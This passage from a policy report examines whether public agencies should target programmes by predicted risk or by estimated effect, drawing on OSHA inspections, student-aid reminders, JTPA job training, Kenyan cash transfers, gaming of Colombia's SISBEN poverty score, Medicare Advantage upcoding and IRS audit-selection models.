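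In the usual notation, *Y*(0) is a person's outcome if the agency does nothing and *Y*(1) the outcome if it acts. Let both equal 1 for someone in work after a year and 0 for anyone else. A risk model estimates E[*Y*(0) | *x*], the average outcome without action for people whose file contains the information *x*. The effect is

τ(*x*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *x*]

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the course. But a trial assigns the course at random, so comparing people with similar files in the two groups gives an estimate of its effect on them.

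Risk is a good substitute for the effect if the two rise together. If the course cut unemployment by a tenth in every group, it would put 8 more people in work in group A, 6 in B and 3 in C, and ranking the groups by risk or by effect would give the same order. If it mainly helps people who are already close to finding a job, as in the table, the two rankings conflict. An agency that has only predicted risk cannot tell whether they agree.

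### Workplace inspections: predicted injuries did nearly as well

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal regulator of workplace safety, ran a programme that allocated some inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses this random allocation to estimate the effect of an inspection. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent. This implies that a typical workplace in the study would otherwise have had about 27.

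The researchers then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have averted under other selection rules. It could have averted up to twice as many as it did by inspecting the workplaces where it could expect to avert the most injuries, and nearly that many by inspecting those with the highest predicted number of injuries.

We would expect such a close result if inspections reduce injuries by a roughly constant percentage. With a 9 per cent reduction, a workplace heading for 60 injuries avoids 5.4 of them and one heading for 20 avoids 1.8, so ranking workplaces by predicted injuries gives the same order as ranking them by injuries avoided. This is useful to an agency because it can predict injuries from ordinary records and needs a trial only to check whether it can safely use those predictions to target inspections.

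These gains are simulated, because OSHA implemented neither rule. Johnson and colleagues say in their working paper that the programme targeted dangerous establishments, so the close match between risk and effect may not hold for workplaces that OSHA had considered safe.

Another weakness is that employers supply the injury figures. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, an older commentary, argues from OSHA's enforcement data that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many fully compliant firms. Such targeting also misses firms that report inaccurately or have hazards that have not yet caused grave harm. Inspecting a fully compliant firm may prevent little, even if the firm has many injuries. A model that predicts the effect of inspections could learn to avoid such firms, but it could not easily identify firms that hide injuries, because the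 trial would measure the effect using the same employer reports.

### Student-aid reminders: the students least likely to apply gained little

American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018 the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural-science organisation, tested whether reminders would get more students to file by a priority deadline in June. The students were at community colleges and had not renewed by February. The control group received their college's usual emails, and the others also received texts and emails that prompted them to make a plan or warned them of what they could lose.

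The 2017 trial covered 25,167 students, half of whom got the reminders. Filing by the deadline rose from 37 to 43 per cent. In the 2018 trial of 40,638 students, it rose from 38 to 50 per cent.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) examines which students a college should remind to file for financial aid if it can reach only half of them. An obvious choice is the half least likely to file without a reminder, since they have the most room to improve. A college could identify them from past records, without running a trial.

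To estimate effects directly, the researchers used a causal forest. This method draws thousands of random samples from the trial data and repeatedly splits each one into smaller groups of students, choosing the splits that make the effect of the reminder differ most between groups. For each student, it gives more weight to the trial participants who often end up in the same group as her. Her estimated effect is the weighted filing rate of participants who got the reminder minus the weighted rate of those who didn't.

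They also tried a simpler model in which the reminder adds a fixed amount *β* to the log-odds of filing:

log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *α*(*x*) + *βT*

Here *P* is the probability of filing, *T* is 1 for a student who gets reminders and 0 for one who does not, and *α*(*x*) comes from a prediction of what the student would do without them. A fixed shift in log-odds changes probabilities near 50 per cent the most. If *β* is 0.25, for example, the reminders raise a 5 per cent chance of filing to 6.3 per cent, a 50 per cent chance to 56.2 per cent and a 95 per cent chance to 96.1 per cent.

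The researchers fitted each rule on nine-tenths of the 2017 data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every tenth. The table shows the benefit each rule would have achieved by reminding half the students, as a share of the benefit of reminding them all.

| Half of the students chosen by | Share of the total benefit |
|---|---|
| Lowest predicted chance of filing | Less than a third |
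| Lottery | 50% |
| Effect estimated by the causal forest | 68% |
| Effect estimated by the simpler model | About 75% |

Reminding the students least likely to file without a reminder did worse than choosing students at random. Reminding those most likely to file did well, and even beat the causal forest when the college could reach a large share of students. The reminder was a weak intervention, and it seems to have worked best on students who were already close to filing. Some of those least likely to file had left college. Once the records showed who was still enrolled, enrolment alone separated students with large and small effects about as well as the causal forest did.

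Athey and colleagues cite a similar result from a company's programme to keep customers, where targeting those most at risk of leaving did considerably worse than targeting by estimated effect. They do not claim that this pattern is general, and the inspection study shows that it isn't. Filing by the deadline is also a proxy, because the deadline was not binding and the college presumably wanted students ultimately to receive aid and continue their studies. A student who files in May instead of July counts as a success in the trial even if she would have received the same grant by filing in July.

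### Job training: the rewarded outcomes did not track the gains

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) programme, which began in 1982, offered training and help with job search to Americans on low incomes through more than 600 local centres. Each year, the federal government set targets for the share of participants in work, either when they left the programme or 13 weeks later, and for the average wage of those who had found jobs. It supplied a statistical model for adjusting the targets to local conditions and to the kinds of people a centre served. Depending on the state, a successful centre's regular budget could rise by as much as 20 to 30 per cent.

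These targets measured *Y*(1), the outcome after training, but not what would have happened without it. Suppose the employment office in the earlier example finds a fourth group, in which 5 per cent would be out of work without the course and 4 per cent with it. The office can enrol this group and report that 96 per cent of its participants have jobs, although the course put only one extra person in a hundred into work. Choosing participants for their short-run results instead of their expected long-run gain is called cream skimming. It is harmless if the people with the best prospects also gain the most.

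Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, tested whether the targets tracked the gains, using an experiment at 16 of the centres. After staff accepted applicants, a lottery gave some access to the programme and shut the others out for 18 months. Surveys recorded jobs and earnings over the 18 months after the lottery, and over 30 months for a smaller sample.

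The researchers sorted the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education, welfare receipt and training centre. For each subgroup they estimated the programme's effect on earnings and employment, then checked whether the effect was larger in subgroups that did better on the performance measures. Because 37 per cent of the women and 41 per cent of the men in the treatment group never took part, the researchers scaled up the estimates to reflect the effect on those who did.

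The table shows some of the earnings results, with standard errors in brackets. The employment figures are rescaled to a difference of 10 percentage points.

| Difference between subgroups | Change in the programme's effect on earnings over 18 months | Change in its effect over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Women: average hourly wage on leaving $1 higher | −$578 (304) | −$1,730 (1,281) |
| Men: average hourly wage on leaving $1 higher | +$465 (395) | −$1,406 (1,653) |
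| Women: employment after 13 weeks 10 points higher | +$151 (148) | −$187 (624) |
| Men: employment after 13 weeks 10 points higher | +$258 (249) | +$1,872 (984) |

If the measures had been good proxies, all these figures would be clearly positive, but only the last comes close. Heckman and colleagues estimated 32 such relationships, using four performance measures and four outcomes for each sex. Twenty were negative. Seven were statistically significant at the 10 per cent level, and four of those were negative. No measure explained more than about 12 per cent of the variation in effects between subgroups.

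Heckman and colleagues conclude that the rewarded outcomes have essentially no correlation with long-run gains, but the data are not quite that decisive. The estimated effects for subgroups contain a lot of chance variation, which even a good proxy could not explain. However, the performance measures and the effects come partly from the same people, so a subgroup whose trainees happened to find good jobs would tend to look better on both. That should have produced a positive relationship even if there was no real one, yet the experiment showed no consistent sign of it.

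One possible reason is that training encourages some people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later. A measure taken after 13 weeks counts these people as failures. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) compares its results with six other studies of training and employment programmes. Four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results. The most favourable of the six looked at a single course that trained welfare recipients as home health aides, few of whom would have gone on to more education.

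The 16 centres had volunteered for the experiment, so they may not represent other centres. The researchers also could not measure whether the targets made staff work harder. If the targets did, the system could have raised the gains of everyone who took part while still rewarding the wrong centres.

### Whether rewards weakened the measure

The experiment took place while the reward system was running, so a weak link between measure and goal could mean either that the measures were poor from the start or that they got worse once centres had a reason to improve their figures. A comparison over time could separate these explanations. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose estimating the correlation between a performance measure and the organisation's true goal before and after the measure starts to count towards rewards. If the correlation falls, they infer that people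 are gaming the measure.

Using data from a public-sector organisation, Courty and Marschke found evidence consistent with their hypothesis. The later version of their paper, *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, refers to distortions instead of gaming. The broader word fits the test better, because a correlation can also fall without any manipulation. If centres start choosing participants with good job prospects, those participants differ less on the measure, and this narrower range lowers its correlation with the goal, just as a narrower range lowers the correlation among the top 1 per cent of tax returns. An unrelated change in the same year could also lower the correlation. Comparing the measure with one that never carried a reward would help to rule that out.

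The test needs data on both the measure and the goal from before the rewards began. Few agencies will have these data unless they record a new measure for a year or two before they base any funding on it.

### When helping the worst-off is the goal

The comparisons so far assume that an agency wants the largest total benefit, but it may reasonably want something else. The JTPA directed centres to serve "those who can benefit from, and are most in need of, such opportunities", which are two different instructions. A legislature might prefer helping a few people in group A, who face an 80 per cent risk of long unemployment, to helping many in group C, who will mostly manage without help. Ranking by risk would then carry out the legislature's policy, even though the total benefit is lower.

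Some training staff apparently held this view. Heckman and colleagues describe a study of applicants at the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas. Caseworkers there favoured people with low predicted earnings, even though this made the centre's targets harder to meet. There was only weak evidence that the caseworkers favoured people with larger expected gains. Heckman and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that caseworkers cannot predict such gains.

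Need and benefit did not consistently conflict in the JTPA experiment. Over 30 months, the programme raised the earnings of women on welfare by an estimated $3,624 and lowered those of other women by $947, so the needier group did better. But among men, those who had a job when they applied gained $2,839 over 18 months, while those outside the labour force lost $2,194. Of the 16 such comparisons made for each sex, four showed significant differences at the 5 per cent level for women but only one did for men, about the number expected by chance.

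They also compared the whole distribution of earnings in the two groups, assuming that training does not change people's rank. Women in the lowest fifth earned nothing with or without the programme, so the effect there was zero. Above that, the effect was roughly constant at about $800 over 18 months, up to the top tenth. On these figures, choosing poorer women over slightly better-off ones would reduce total earnings only a little, but reserving the programme for the lowest fifth would reduce them a lot.

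If the goal is only to find the people in greatest need, accurate risk prediction is what matters. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies this case with a mathematical model and administrative data on German jobseekers. It measures the share of the worst-off whom a system selects for further screening. In the simplest model, outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves. If an agency screens a fifth of the population using predictions that explain 25 per cent of the variation in outcomes, the model's formula implies that it finds about 44 per cent of the worst-off fifth. Raising the explained variation to 45 per cent increases that share to about 54 per cent, while screening two-fifths of the population with the original predictions increases it to about 69 per cent. An agency with moderately accurate predictions may therefore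 find more of the worst-off by hiring caseworkers than by improving the algorithm, depending on the costs.

Their framework assumes that effective help exists for the people it finds and that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm. Neither assumption always holds. A tax audit does some harm to a compliant filer. In the student-aid trial, a college that focused on the students least likely to file would have sent them a message that did little for them. It might be sensible to keep prioritising those students but offer them different help, perhaps an appointment with an adviser. A low chance of filing is also an imperfect sign of hardship, because some of the students it identifies have dropped out.

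Cash transfers are a harder case for targeting by effect, because poverty is usually the reason for giving the money. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) examines a programme in Kenya run by the charity GiveDirectly. The researchers used machine learning to build rules that select households from easily observed characteristics, taking into account both how poor each household was and how much a transfer would help it. They found that targeting by deprivation alone was unattractive by standard measures of social welfare, unless the decision-maker had an extremely strong preference for redistribution.

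To illustrate such preferences with invented figures, suppose one household spends $200 a year and a transfer would raise this by $50, while another spends $400 and would invest the transfer well enough to raise its spending by $200. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a household already spends, the first household gains ln(250/200) = 0.22 and the second gains ln(600/400) = 0.41, so the second has priority. If the value is inversely proportional to the square of spending, the gains are 1/200 − 1/250 = 0.0010 and 1/400 − 1/600 = 0.0008, so the poorer household has priority. The four spending figures can come from data, but someone has to choose how quickly the value of a dollar falls as spending rises.

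In *GE Effects of Cash Transfers*, Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues (2017), the researchers on the Kenyan trial, set out in advance how they would test whether giving to the most deprived produces the largest effect per dollar. This makes it less likely that they picked a striking result after seeing the data. Their conclusion softened after the 2022 working paper, in which Haushofer and colleagues called targeting by deprivation alone generally unattractive even for someone with highly redistributive preferences. They also warned that simpler prediction methods could lead to different conclusions, so an agency with less sophisticated tools might not reach the same answer from the same trial.

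### How large a trial has to be

A trial large enough to show that a programme works on average is usually too small to show for whom it works. Suppose an agency treats half of *N* people and the outcome has a standard deviation of *σ*. The standard error of the average effect is about 2*σ*/√*N*. If the agency compares the effects in two equal halves of the sample, such as younger and older people, each estimate uses only *N*/2 people, and the difference includes the errors of both estimates. The standard error of the difference is 4*σ*/√*N*, twice as large, so the agency needs four times as many people to measure the difference as precisely as the average effect. If the difference is half the size of the average effect, the agency needs 16 times as many people to have the same chance of detecting it.

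In the student-aid trial, about 40 per cent of students filed, so *σ* is roughly √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49. With 25,167 students, the formula gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points for the average effect, which is the figure Athey and colleagues report. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial needs a standard error about 2.8 times smaller than the effect. Detecting an average effect of 6.4 points therefore takes about 1,800 students, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points between two halves of the sample takes about 29,000.

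Earnings vary much more, so trials of training have to be even larger. The 30-month comparison between women on and off welfare covered 1,147 women, and the reported errors imply a standard error of about $2,190 for the difference between the two effects. By the same rule, a trial would need about 43,000 women to detect a difference of $1,000 reliably. The experiment's estimate of $4,571 was barely statistically significant, and such estimates tend to be too large when the sample is small.

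Both calculations compare just two groups, but an algorithm ranks people on dozens of characteristics at once. Even with a trial of more than 25,000 students, the causal forest's estimates for individuals were unreliable. It exaggerated the differences between students. When it predicted a 10-point gap between two groups, the real gap tended to be about 5.5 to 8 points.

But targeting does not require an accurate estimate for every person. The agency only needs to rank people in roughly the right order, and it can test a complete selection rule on trial data more precisely than it can estimate any one person's effect. The simpler student-aid model did well for this reason. It used a detailed prediction of who would file without a reminder, which is fairly easy to make, and used the trial only to estimate how the reminder's effect varied with that prediction. When Athey and colleagues repeated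 a simulation with half as many students, the causal forest's performance fell more than the simpler model's, unless effects differed greatly between students. An agency with a small trial may do best to keep its risk model and use the trial to learn whether the effect is largest for people at high, middling or low risk.

An agency can gather some of that evidence during ordinary operations. When places run out, several people often have the same score at the cut-off, and drawing lots among them creates a small trial without taking a place from anyone with a higher score. If the cut-off differs between offices or from week to week, the lotteries will cover a range of scores. After a few years, the agency can pool the results and see whether the effect of getting a place rises with the score, although it will learn nothing about people whose scores are high enough that every office always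 serves them.

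## How people and firms respond once a formula is in force

The tax and water studies only simulated their new rules, so nobody could respond to them. For decades, Colombia's government has used a formula to score households and decide who may receive social benefits, and the American government has used one to score patients and decide how much to pay private health insurers. Analysts built both formulas from data that people supplied when they had little or nothing to gain from their answers, and the answers changed once money depended on them.

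### A poverty score with a known cut-off

In the mid-1990s Colombia began to score its poorer households under a system called SISBEN. Municipal staff went door to door with a questionnaire, and a computer program turned each family's answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Other programmes later used the score.

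The score is a sum of points for housing, utilities, education and household make-up. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, by Camacho and Conover, lists the weights in an appendix. A dirt floor earns no points and a cement floor earns 3.70. A family with a cement floor and a true score of 49 could qualify by reporting a dirt floor, which would lower its score to 45.3. A family with four basic appliances could lower its score by about 1.6 points by hiding a washing machine.

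The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality chose when to hold interviews and processed the answers itself. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

In a 2010 draft of the study, Camacho and Conover examine the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. Before officials had the formula, the number of interviews rose sharply ahead of mayoral elections. Many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, so a mayor could please voters by sending interviewers. From 1998, the distribution of scores had a sharp break exactly at the cut-off of 47, with many more people just below it than just above. The break grew over the following years.

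When the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the scores on file, so the people cheating had usually changed the answers rather than the scores. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all of them scored 31 and had the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same person had entered their data.

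A search for families with almost identical answers in the same municipality and month flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97 per cent scored below the cut-off of 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey, and 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997. Because the search selected the places and months with the highest shares of matching families, it would have flagged some people even if nobody had falsified answers. The high share below the cut-off is therefore stronger evidence of manipulation than the number of people flagged.

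Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, in a country of 40 million. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to survey data, and the cost was about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. The estimate does not show how many of the three million were well off. The researchers acknowledge that if the people with lowered scores were in need, the manipulation would have corrected a mistake in the formula.

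### Ruling out honest explanations

Camacho and Conover counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the number leading to each score does not jump around 47, so the formula itself does not seem to have produced the break. Colombia's 1999 recession made more people poor, but when the researchers applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain a benefit by answering falsely, the distribution of scores was smooth around 47 each time.

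Municipalities becoming better at finding poor families would not explain the break at one particular score, because it would have moved the whole distribution towards lower scores. The number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods also stayed fairly steady, apart from the election peaks, and the municipalities holding interviews did not become poorer over time.

The pattern also followed political incentives. In the six months before a mayoral election, the break was larger in municipalities where the previous race had been closer. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitiveness was associated with a 0.18-standard-deviation increase in the size of the break. The researchers found no such relationship in the preceding six months, or in the same months a year earlier. This suggests that local politicians were involved, although it does not rule out lying by families or interviewers.

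A break in the distribution of scores at the cut-off is strong evidence of gaming, because there is no reason for families' true circumstances to cluster on one side of an administrative line. It is a poor measure of how much gaming occurs, since someone who invents a score of 31 does not add to the cluster just below 47. If there is no cut-off and the benefit rises gradually with the score, people may gain from every extra point without leaving a break.

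### Three redesigns of SISBEN

In 2005 the government introduced a second version with a new questionnaire and formula. According to Camacho and Conover, it kept the new formula secret. The score now also depended on the official class of the neighbourhood, and people soon asked for a lower class on their forms, which nobody checked. *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), from the national council on economic and social policy (CONPES), describes this episode and the later redesigns. The third version, in use from 2011, dropped neighbourhood class.

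Under the third version of SISBEN, municipal offices could calculate a provisional score before the national planning department issued the official one, so staff and residents could find out which changes lowered it. Keeping a formula secret gives little protection if people can change an answer and see the new score. In one case on file, a family that had lived in a house reported in January that it lived in a single room. With nothing else changed, its score fell from 12 to 5.1. One type of dwelling made up no more than 7 per cent of homes in surveys, but 24 per cent in the SISBEN records for large cities and 43 per cent in those for rural areas.

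People could also keep a low score without telling a new lie, by leaving their record unchanged when their lives improved. In 2016, the information on about three-quarters of those registered dated from 2009 to 2011. Focus group participants believed that getting a job or buying household goods would raise their score and end their benefits. Families that expected a lower score, however, had a reason to ask for another interview.

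Between 2011 and 2015, the share of registered people with scores of 50 or less rose from 70 to 78 per cent, although the national rate of income poverty fell from 34 to 28 per cent. Gaming cannot fully explain this, because errors also increased when the planning department calculated scores for people in an independent household survey, which false answers to SISBEN interviewers could not have affected. In that survey, the share of people above the income-poverty line who scored below 50 rose from 46.8 to 49.9 per cent, and the share of poor people who did not score below 50 rose from 19.8 to 28.5 per cent. CONPES attributes the first increase partly to outdated weights based on the 2005 census. Falling poverty may also have contributed, since people who had recently left poverty could still live in the same kind of house.

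The fourth version estimates a household's capacity to earn income. The planning department fitted the equation

ln *yᵢ* = *Xᵢβ*_τ + *μ*_τᵢ

to a national household survey from 2015. Here *yᵢ* is income per person, *Xᵢ* contains characteristics such as employment, housing and possessions, and *μ* is the error. The method, quantile regression, estimates a chosen percentile *τ* of income among similar households instead of the average. The design provides for separate estimates for 64 geographical areas and another model for Bogotá. Because the survey is continuous, the department can update the weights without waiting for a census.

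Under the plan, municipalities would also lose their local databases, so they could no longer calculate scores in advance. The planning department (DNP) would check answers against other official records, and staff could make unannounced visits to households with inconsistent answers. According to DNP, the new system has been in use since 2021. The system sorts people into four groups, which Cali's city government (Alcaldía de Cali) describes as running from extreme poverty (A) to not poor (D). In 2026, El Cronista's *Cambia el Sisbén para siempre* reported that the department was combining health, social security, tax and property records to detect undeclared income.

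These checks address false answers more directly than new weights could. Earlier checks had already found a family with a score of 17 that declared no income, although the father earned more than 6.4 million pesos a month. But such records contain little about cash earnings from informal work. For those earnings, the fourth version still takes weights estimated from a survey that offered no benefits and applies them to answers that can qualify people for one.

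### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, offers two kinds of cover. In traditional Medicare, the government mostly pays doctors and hospitals for the services they provide. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. If that amount were the same for every member, insurers would profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones.

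Medicare therefore adjusts the payment for risk. Doctors record a patient's diagnoses during the year, and the insurer reports them to the government. The formula groups the diagnoses into conditions, adds a weight for each condition to a weight for age and sex, and produces a risk score. The government then multiplies a base payment by this score to set what it pays the following year:

payment = base × (*a* + Σ *wₖDₖ*)

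In this simplified version, *a* is the weight for age and sex, *Dₖ* is 1 if the patient has condition *k* on file and 0 if not, and *wₖ* is the weight for that condition. In an invented example, the base is $12,000 and a woman's weights are 0.5 for age and sex, 0.3 for heart failure and 0.2 for diabetes. These sum to 1, so her insurer receives $12,000 a year. If a doctor adds a diagnosis of depression with a weight of 0.3, the insurer receives $15,600.

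Analysts estimate the weights from traditional Medicare, where the government can see diagnoses and the cost of care. Geruso and Layton (2020) point out in *Upcoding* that diagnoses do not affect most payments to providers there. A doctor in traditional Medicare has little financial reason to record a mild condition that needs no treatment, but an insurer in Medicare Advantage may gain thousands of dollars from the same entry.

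### A better formula changed whom insurers enrolled

Medicare began adjusting payments for diagnoses in 2004 because private plans had attracted people who were cheaper than average. *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014) examines the effects of this change. Plans then enrolled people with higher risk scores, as the government had hoped. But a 2012 draft by Brown and colleagues reports that these people cost significantly less than others with the same score, and that overpayments rose.

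Their explanation is that costs vary more among people with high predicted costs. Suppose that people with a score of 0.5 cost between $3,000 and $9,000, with an average of $6,000, while people with a score of 2 cost between $8,000 and $40,000, with an average of $24,000. An insurer gains $3,000 by attracting the cheapest person in the first group and $16,000 by attracting the cheapest person in the second. Before the reform, almost all sick people were unprofitable. Afterwards, someone with a serious diagnosis but modest needs could be the most profitable member.

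In a 2011 draft, Brown and colleagues put the resulting excess payments at $30 billion in 2006, or nearly 8 per cent of all Medicare spending. In another 2011 draft, they put them at $23 billion, or about 6 per cent. The amount evidently depends on the method, but in both drafts they found that it rose after the reform.

To isolate selection, an analyst has to compare people whose scores insurers have not influenced. The analyst can do this by using people's diagnoses and costs in traditional Medicare before any of them join a private plan. If those who later join cost less than those with the same score who stay, the difference comes from who joined. Insurers may not have deliberately turned anyone away, since people who use little care for their diagnoses may find private plans more attractive, but the government overpays in either case.

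### Telling more coding from sicker patients

Insurers can also increase the payments they receive by recording more diagnoses for existing members, a practice known as upcoding. Geruso and Layton studied this by tracking how risk scores changed across whole markets as private plans gained members. Comparing average scores in private plans and traditional Medicare would not isolate upcoding, because their members differ in health.

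For example, a county with 50 healthy people, who would each score 0.5 in traditional Medicare, and 50 sick people, who would each score 1.5, has an average score of 1.0. If 20 healthy people move to a private plan that codes exactly as traditional Medicare does, the plan's average is 0.5 and the average among those who stay rises to 1.125. The county's average is still 1.0, because selection only moves people between the plan and traditional Medicare.

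If the plan's coding adds 10 per cent to every member's score, its members average 0.55 and the county's average becomes 1.01. Comparing 0.55 directly with 1.125 would have made the plan appear to be under-reporting illness. More generally, if private plans enrol a share *s* of the county, their members would have averaged *r* under traditional coding, and the plans inflate scores by a proportion *δ*, the county's average rises by *δsr*. When *δ* is zero, the average doesn't change, whoever enrols in the private plans.

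Geruso and Layton estimate that members of private plans have risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The inflation was greater where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated. This makes sense because insurers receive the payment but doctors record the diagnoses, and an insurer that owns a practice has more control over what its doctors record. The cost to Medicare exceeds $2 billion, according to *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion* (2015), UT Austin's press summary of the working paper.

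The method can mislead if health was changing for other reasons in the counties where private plans grew fastest. If retirees there were becoming sicker, average scores would have risen without any change in coding. An analyst therefore needs evidence on health that does not depend on the insurers' own diagnoses.

### More complete records can still lead to overpayment

Insurers reply that higher scores partly reflect more complete records. This is plausible, because a plan that looks for untreated illness may find some. The estimate of 6 to 16 per cent measures how differently the two systems code, not how many of the extra diagnoses are false.

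The government can overpay even if every diagnosis is true. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, costs are measured as spending above that of a healthy person.

| Depression | People | Extra cost per person | Recorded in traditional Medicare | Recorded by the private plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10 | $4,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Mild | 10 | $500 | No | Yes |
| None | 80 | $0 | No | No |

In traditional Medicare, the 10 people with a diagnosis cost $4,000 extra on average and the other 90 cost about $56, so the formula gives depression a weight worth about $3,944. If a private plan with the same mix of members records all 20 cases, the government pays it about $84,400 for costs of $45,000. The plan's more accurate medical record makes the payment less accurate, because the weight was based on the cases doctors used to record, and the newly recorded cases cost less on average.

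The insurers' argument would justify the higher payment only if the newly recorded patients cost about as much as the patients whose records were used to set the weights. An audit that confirms the diagnoses cannot show whether they do, since all 20 would pass.

### Correcting a formula changes the data again

In this example, Medicare could refit the weight to the plan's own records. The 20 people with a diagnosis cost $2,250 each on average, so the new weight would make the total payment equal the $45,000 cost of their care. But Medicare would then underpay any plan that still recorded only severe cases. If the first plan then searched harder and found another 10 people with symptoms too slight to cost anything, it would receive $67,500 for the same $45,000 of care. The refitted weight is correct only for the coding that produced it, and the plan still has a reason to find more cases because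 each one adds $2,250 to its payment.

Medicare also applies a uniform cut to every plan's score. This avoids refitting each weight but treats careful and aggressive coders alike. According to UT Austin's summary, score inflation ranges from 6 to 16 per cent across plans. A cut that offsets 6 per cent inflation would leave scores about 9 per cent too high at a plan with 16 per cent inflation. Both plans would have as much reason as before to add diagnoses.

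Geruso, quoted by UT Austin, recommends giving less weight in the formula to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. The version that Medicare phased in between 2024 and 2026 does some of this. It drops some diagnoses and gives diabetes the same weight with or without complications, so recording a more serious form of the disease no longer raises the score by itself.

This remedy can worsen selection. Brown and colleagues reported in a 2011 draft that insurers selected less on characteristics in the formula and more on those outside it. If a condition is easy to exaggerate but expensive to treat, removing its weight stops insurers from profiting by recording it but gives them a reason to avoid people who have it. Restoring the weight reverses both effects. An agency has to judge which response would cost more, and data collected under one version of the formula show only part of the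 response to the other.

SISBEN's designers faced the same difficulty when they dropped neighbourhood class from the score. They could calculate how the remaining variables related to poverty in the 2005 census, but not how people would report their type of dwelling once it mattered more. To correct the model in advance with Hennessy and Goodhart's method, they would have needed to know how hard it was to falsify each answer, which probably differed between a family hiding a washing machine and an official inventing 45,000 interviews.

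Researchers could detect the problem in both countries because Colombia had household surveys whose answers did not decide anyone's benefits, and Medicare had patients whose diagnoses did not decide most payments. These are also the obvious data for refitting the weights, but the Medicare group shrinks as more people join private plans, and the patients who remain may differ increasingly from those whose payments the formula sets.

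## Official audits of the IRS's newer selection models

In Colombia and in Medicare, researchers could detect distorted data because they also had records from people with little to gain from their answers. The IRS has a different kind of check: random audits, which include returns regardless of score. For decades it has used these audits to build its main score for individual returns. Several of its newer models do not learn from audit results. Two watchdogs, TIGTA and GAO, have examined how much the IRS knows about whether these models work.

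### A score built on random audits

The IRS introduced its discriminant function (DIF) in 1969. The IRS (2006) explained in its manual that analysts had developed the formulas from National Research Program data, and that a higher score generally meant greater audit potential. In 1999 GAO said the formulas were designed to identify the returns most likely to have a tax change. DIF's objective is therefore close to that of the classifiers in the tax simulations, which predicted whether a return was wrong but not by how much.

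DIF is a supervised model, which means it learns from labelled cases, here the random audits. These audits are expensive, and formulas based on them become outdated. TIGTA (2009) found that audits of returns selected by formulas updated with the newer random audits were becoming more productive. In another report, TIGTA urged the IRS to update the scoring models more often and noted that the agency had last revised its procedures for developing them in May 2014.

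The IRS and TIGTA have long disagreed about whether the results of ordinary audits could help improve return selection. The IRS rejected the recommendations in TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation* (2019), replying that random audits already supported DIF and that the ordinary audit results TIGTA cited contained nothing it could act on. TIGTA maintained that the IRS should use them. The IRS's position was reasonable, because ordinary audits cover only the returns that somebody chose to examine, but the same defence does not apply to models that are not supported by random audits.

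### Scores built on unusual returns

TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025) describes four newer models. They are unsupervised, meaning they search current returns for patterns without labels showing which returns were wrong.

| Model | Returns it covers | What produces a high score | How the IRS uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIF | Individuals | Features that went with errors in random audits | Ranks returns for possible audit |
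| Classification model | Individuals, after DIF has ranked them | A line that differs from its expected amount | Suggests three issues to the examiner |
| Return selection model | Individuals | A large total risk across the lines | Pilot only |
| Line Anomaly Recommender | Corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million | Lines that differ from their expected amounts | Helps choose cases for new examiners |
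| Large Partnership Compliance model | The largest partnerships | Unusual figures, and features that specialists consider risky | Helps specialists choose cases |

The classification model learns how the lines on a return usually relate to one another. It calculates an expected amount for each line the taxpayer filled in and assigns higher risk scores to lines further from that amount. Suppose a plumber reports $45,000 in vehicle costs when the rest of the return suggests $15,000. The $30,000 gap would produce a high score whether the plumber invented the costs or bought a van. Unlike a supervised model, an unsupervised one can't learn from past audits how often such gaps turned out to be errors.

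A model of this kind can also miss common forms of evasion. If every café takes $500,000 a year and reports $400,000, the model will learn to predict $400,000, which matches what the cafés report. An honest café that reported the full $500,000 would look unusual. The individual return selection model partly guards against flagging the honest café, because it assumes for many lines of the return that cheats report too little income or too many expenses, but it would still miss the other cafés.

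In 2023 GAO raised this problem about an older partnership model, in use since 2018, which also flags outliers. The IRS had cited research on how partnerships respond to their peers to justify its assumptions. But that research suggested partnerships copy competitors who have cut their taxes by breaking the rules, which would make rule-breakers look less unusual over time. The researchers had also compared partnerships of similar size in the same industry, while the IRS considered size and industry separately.

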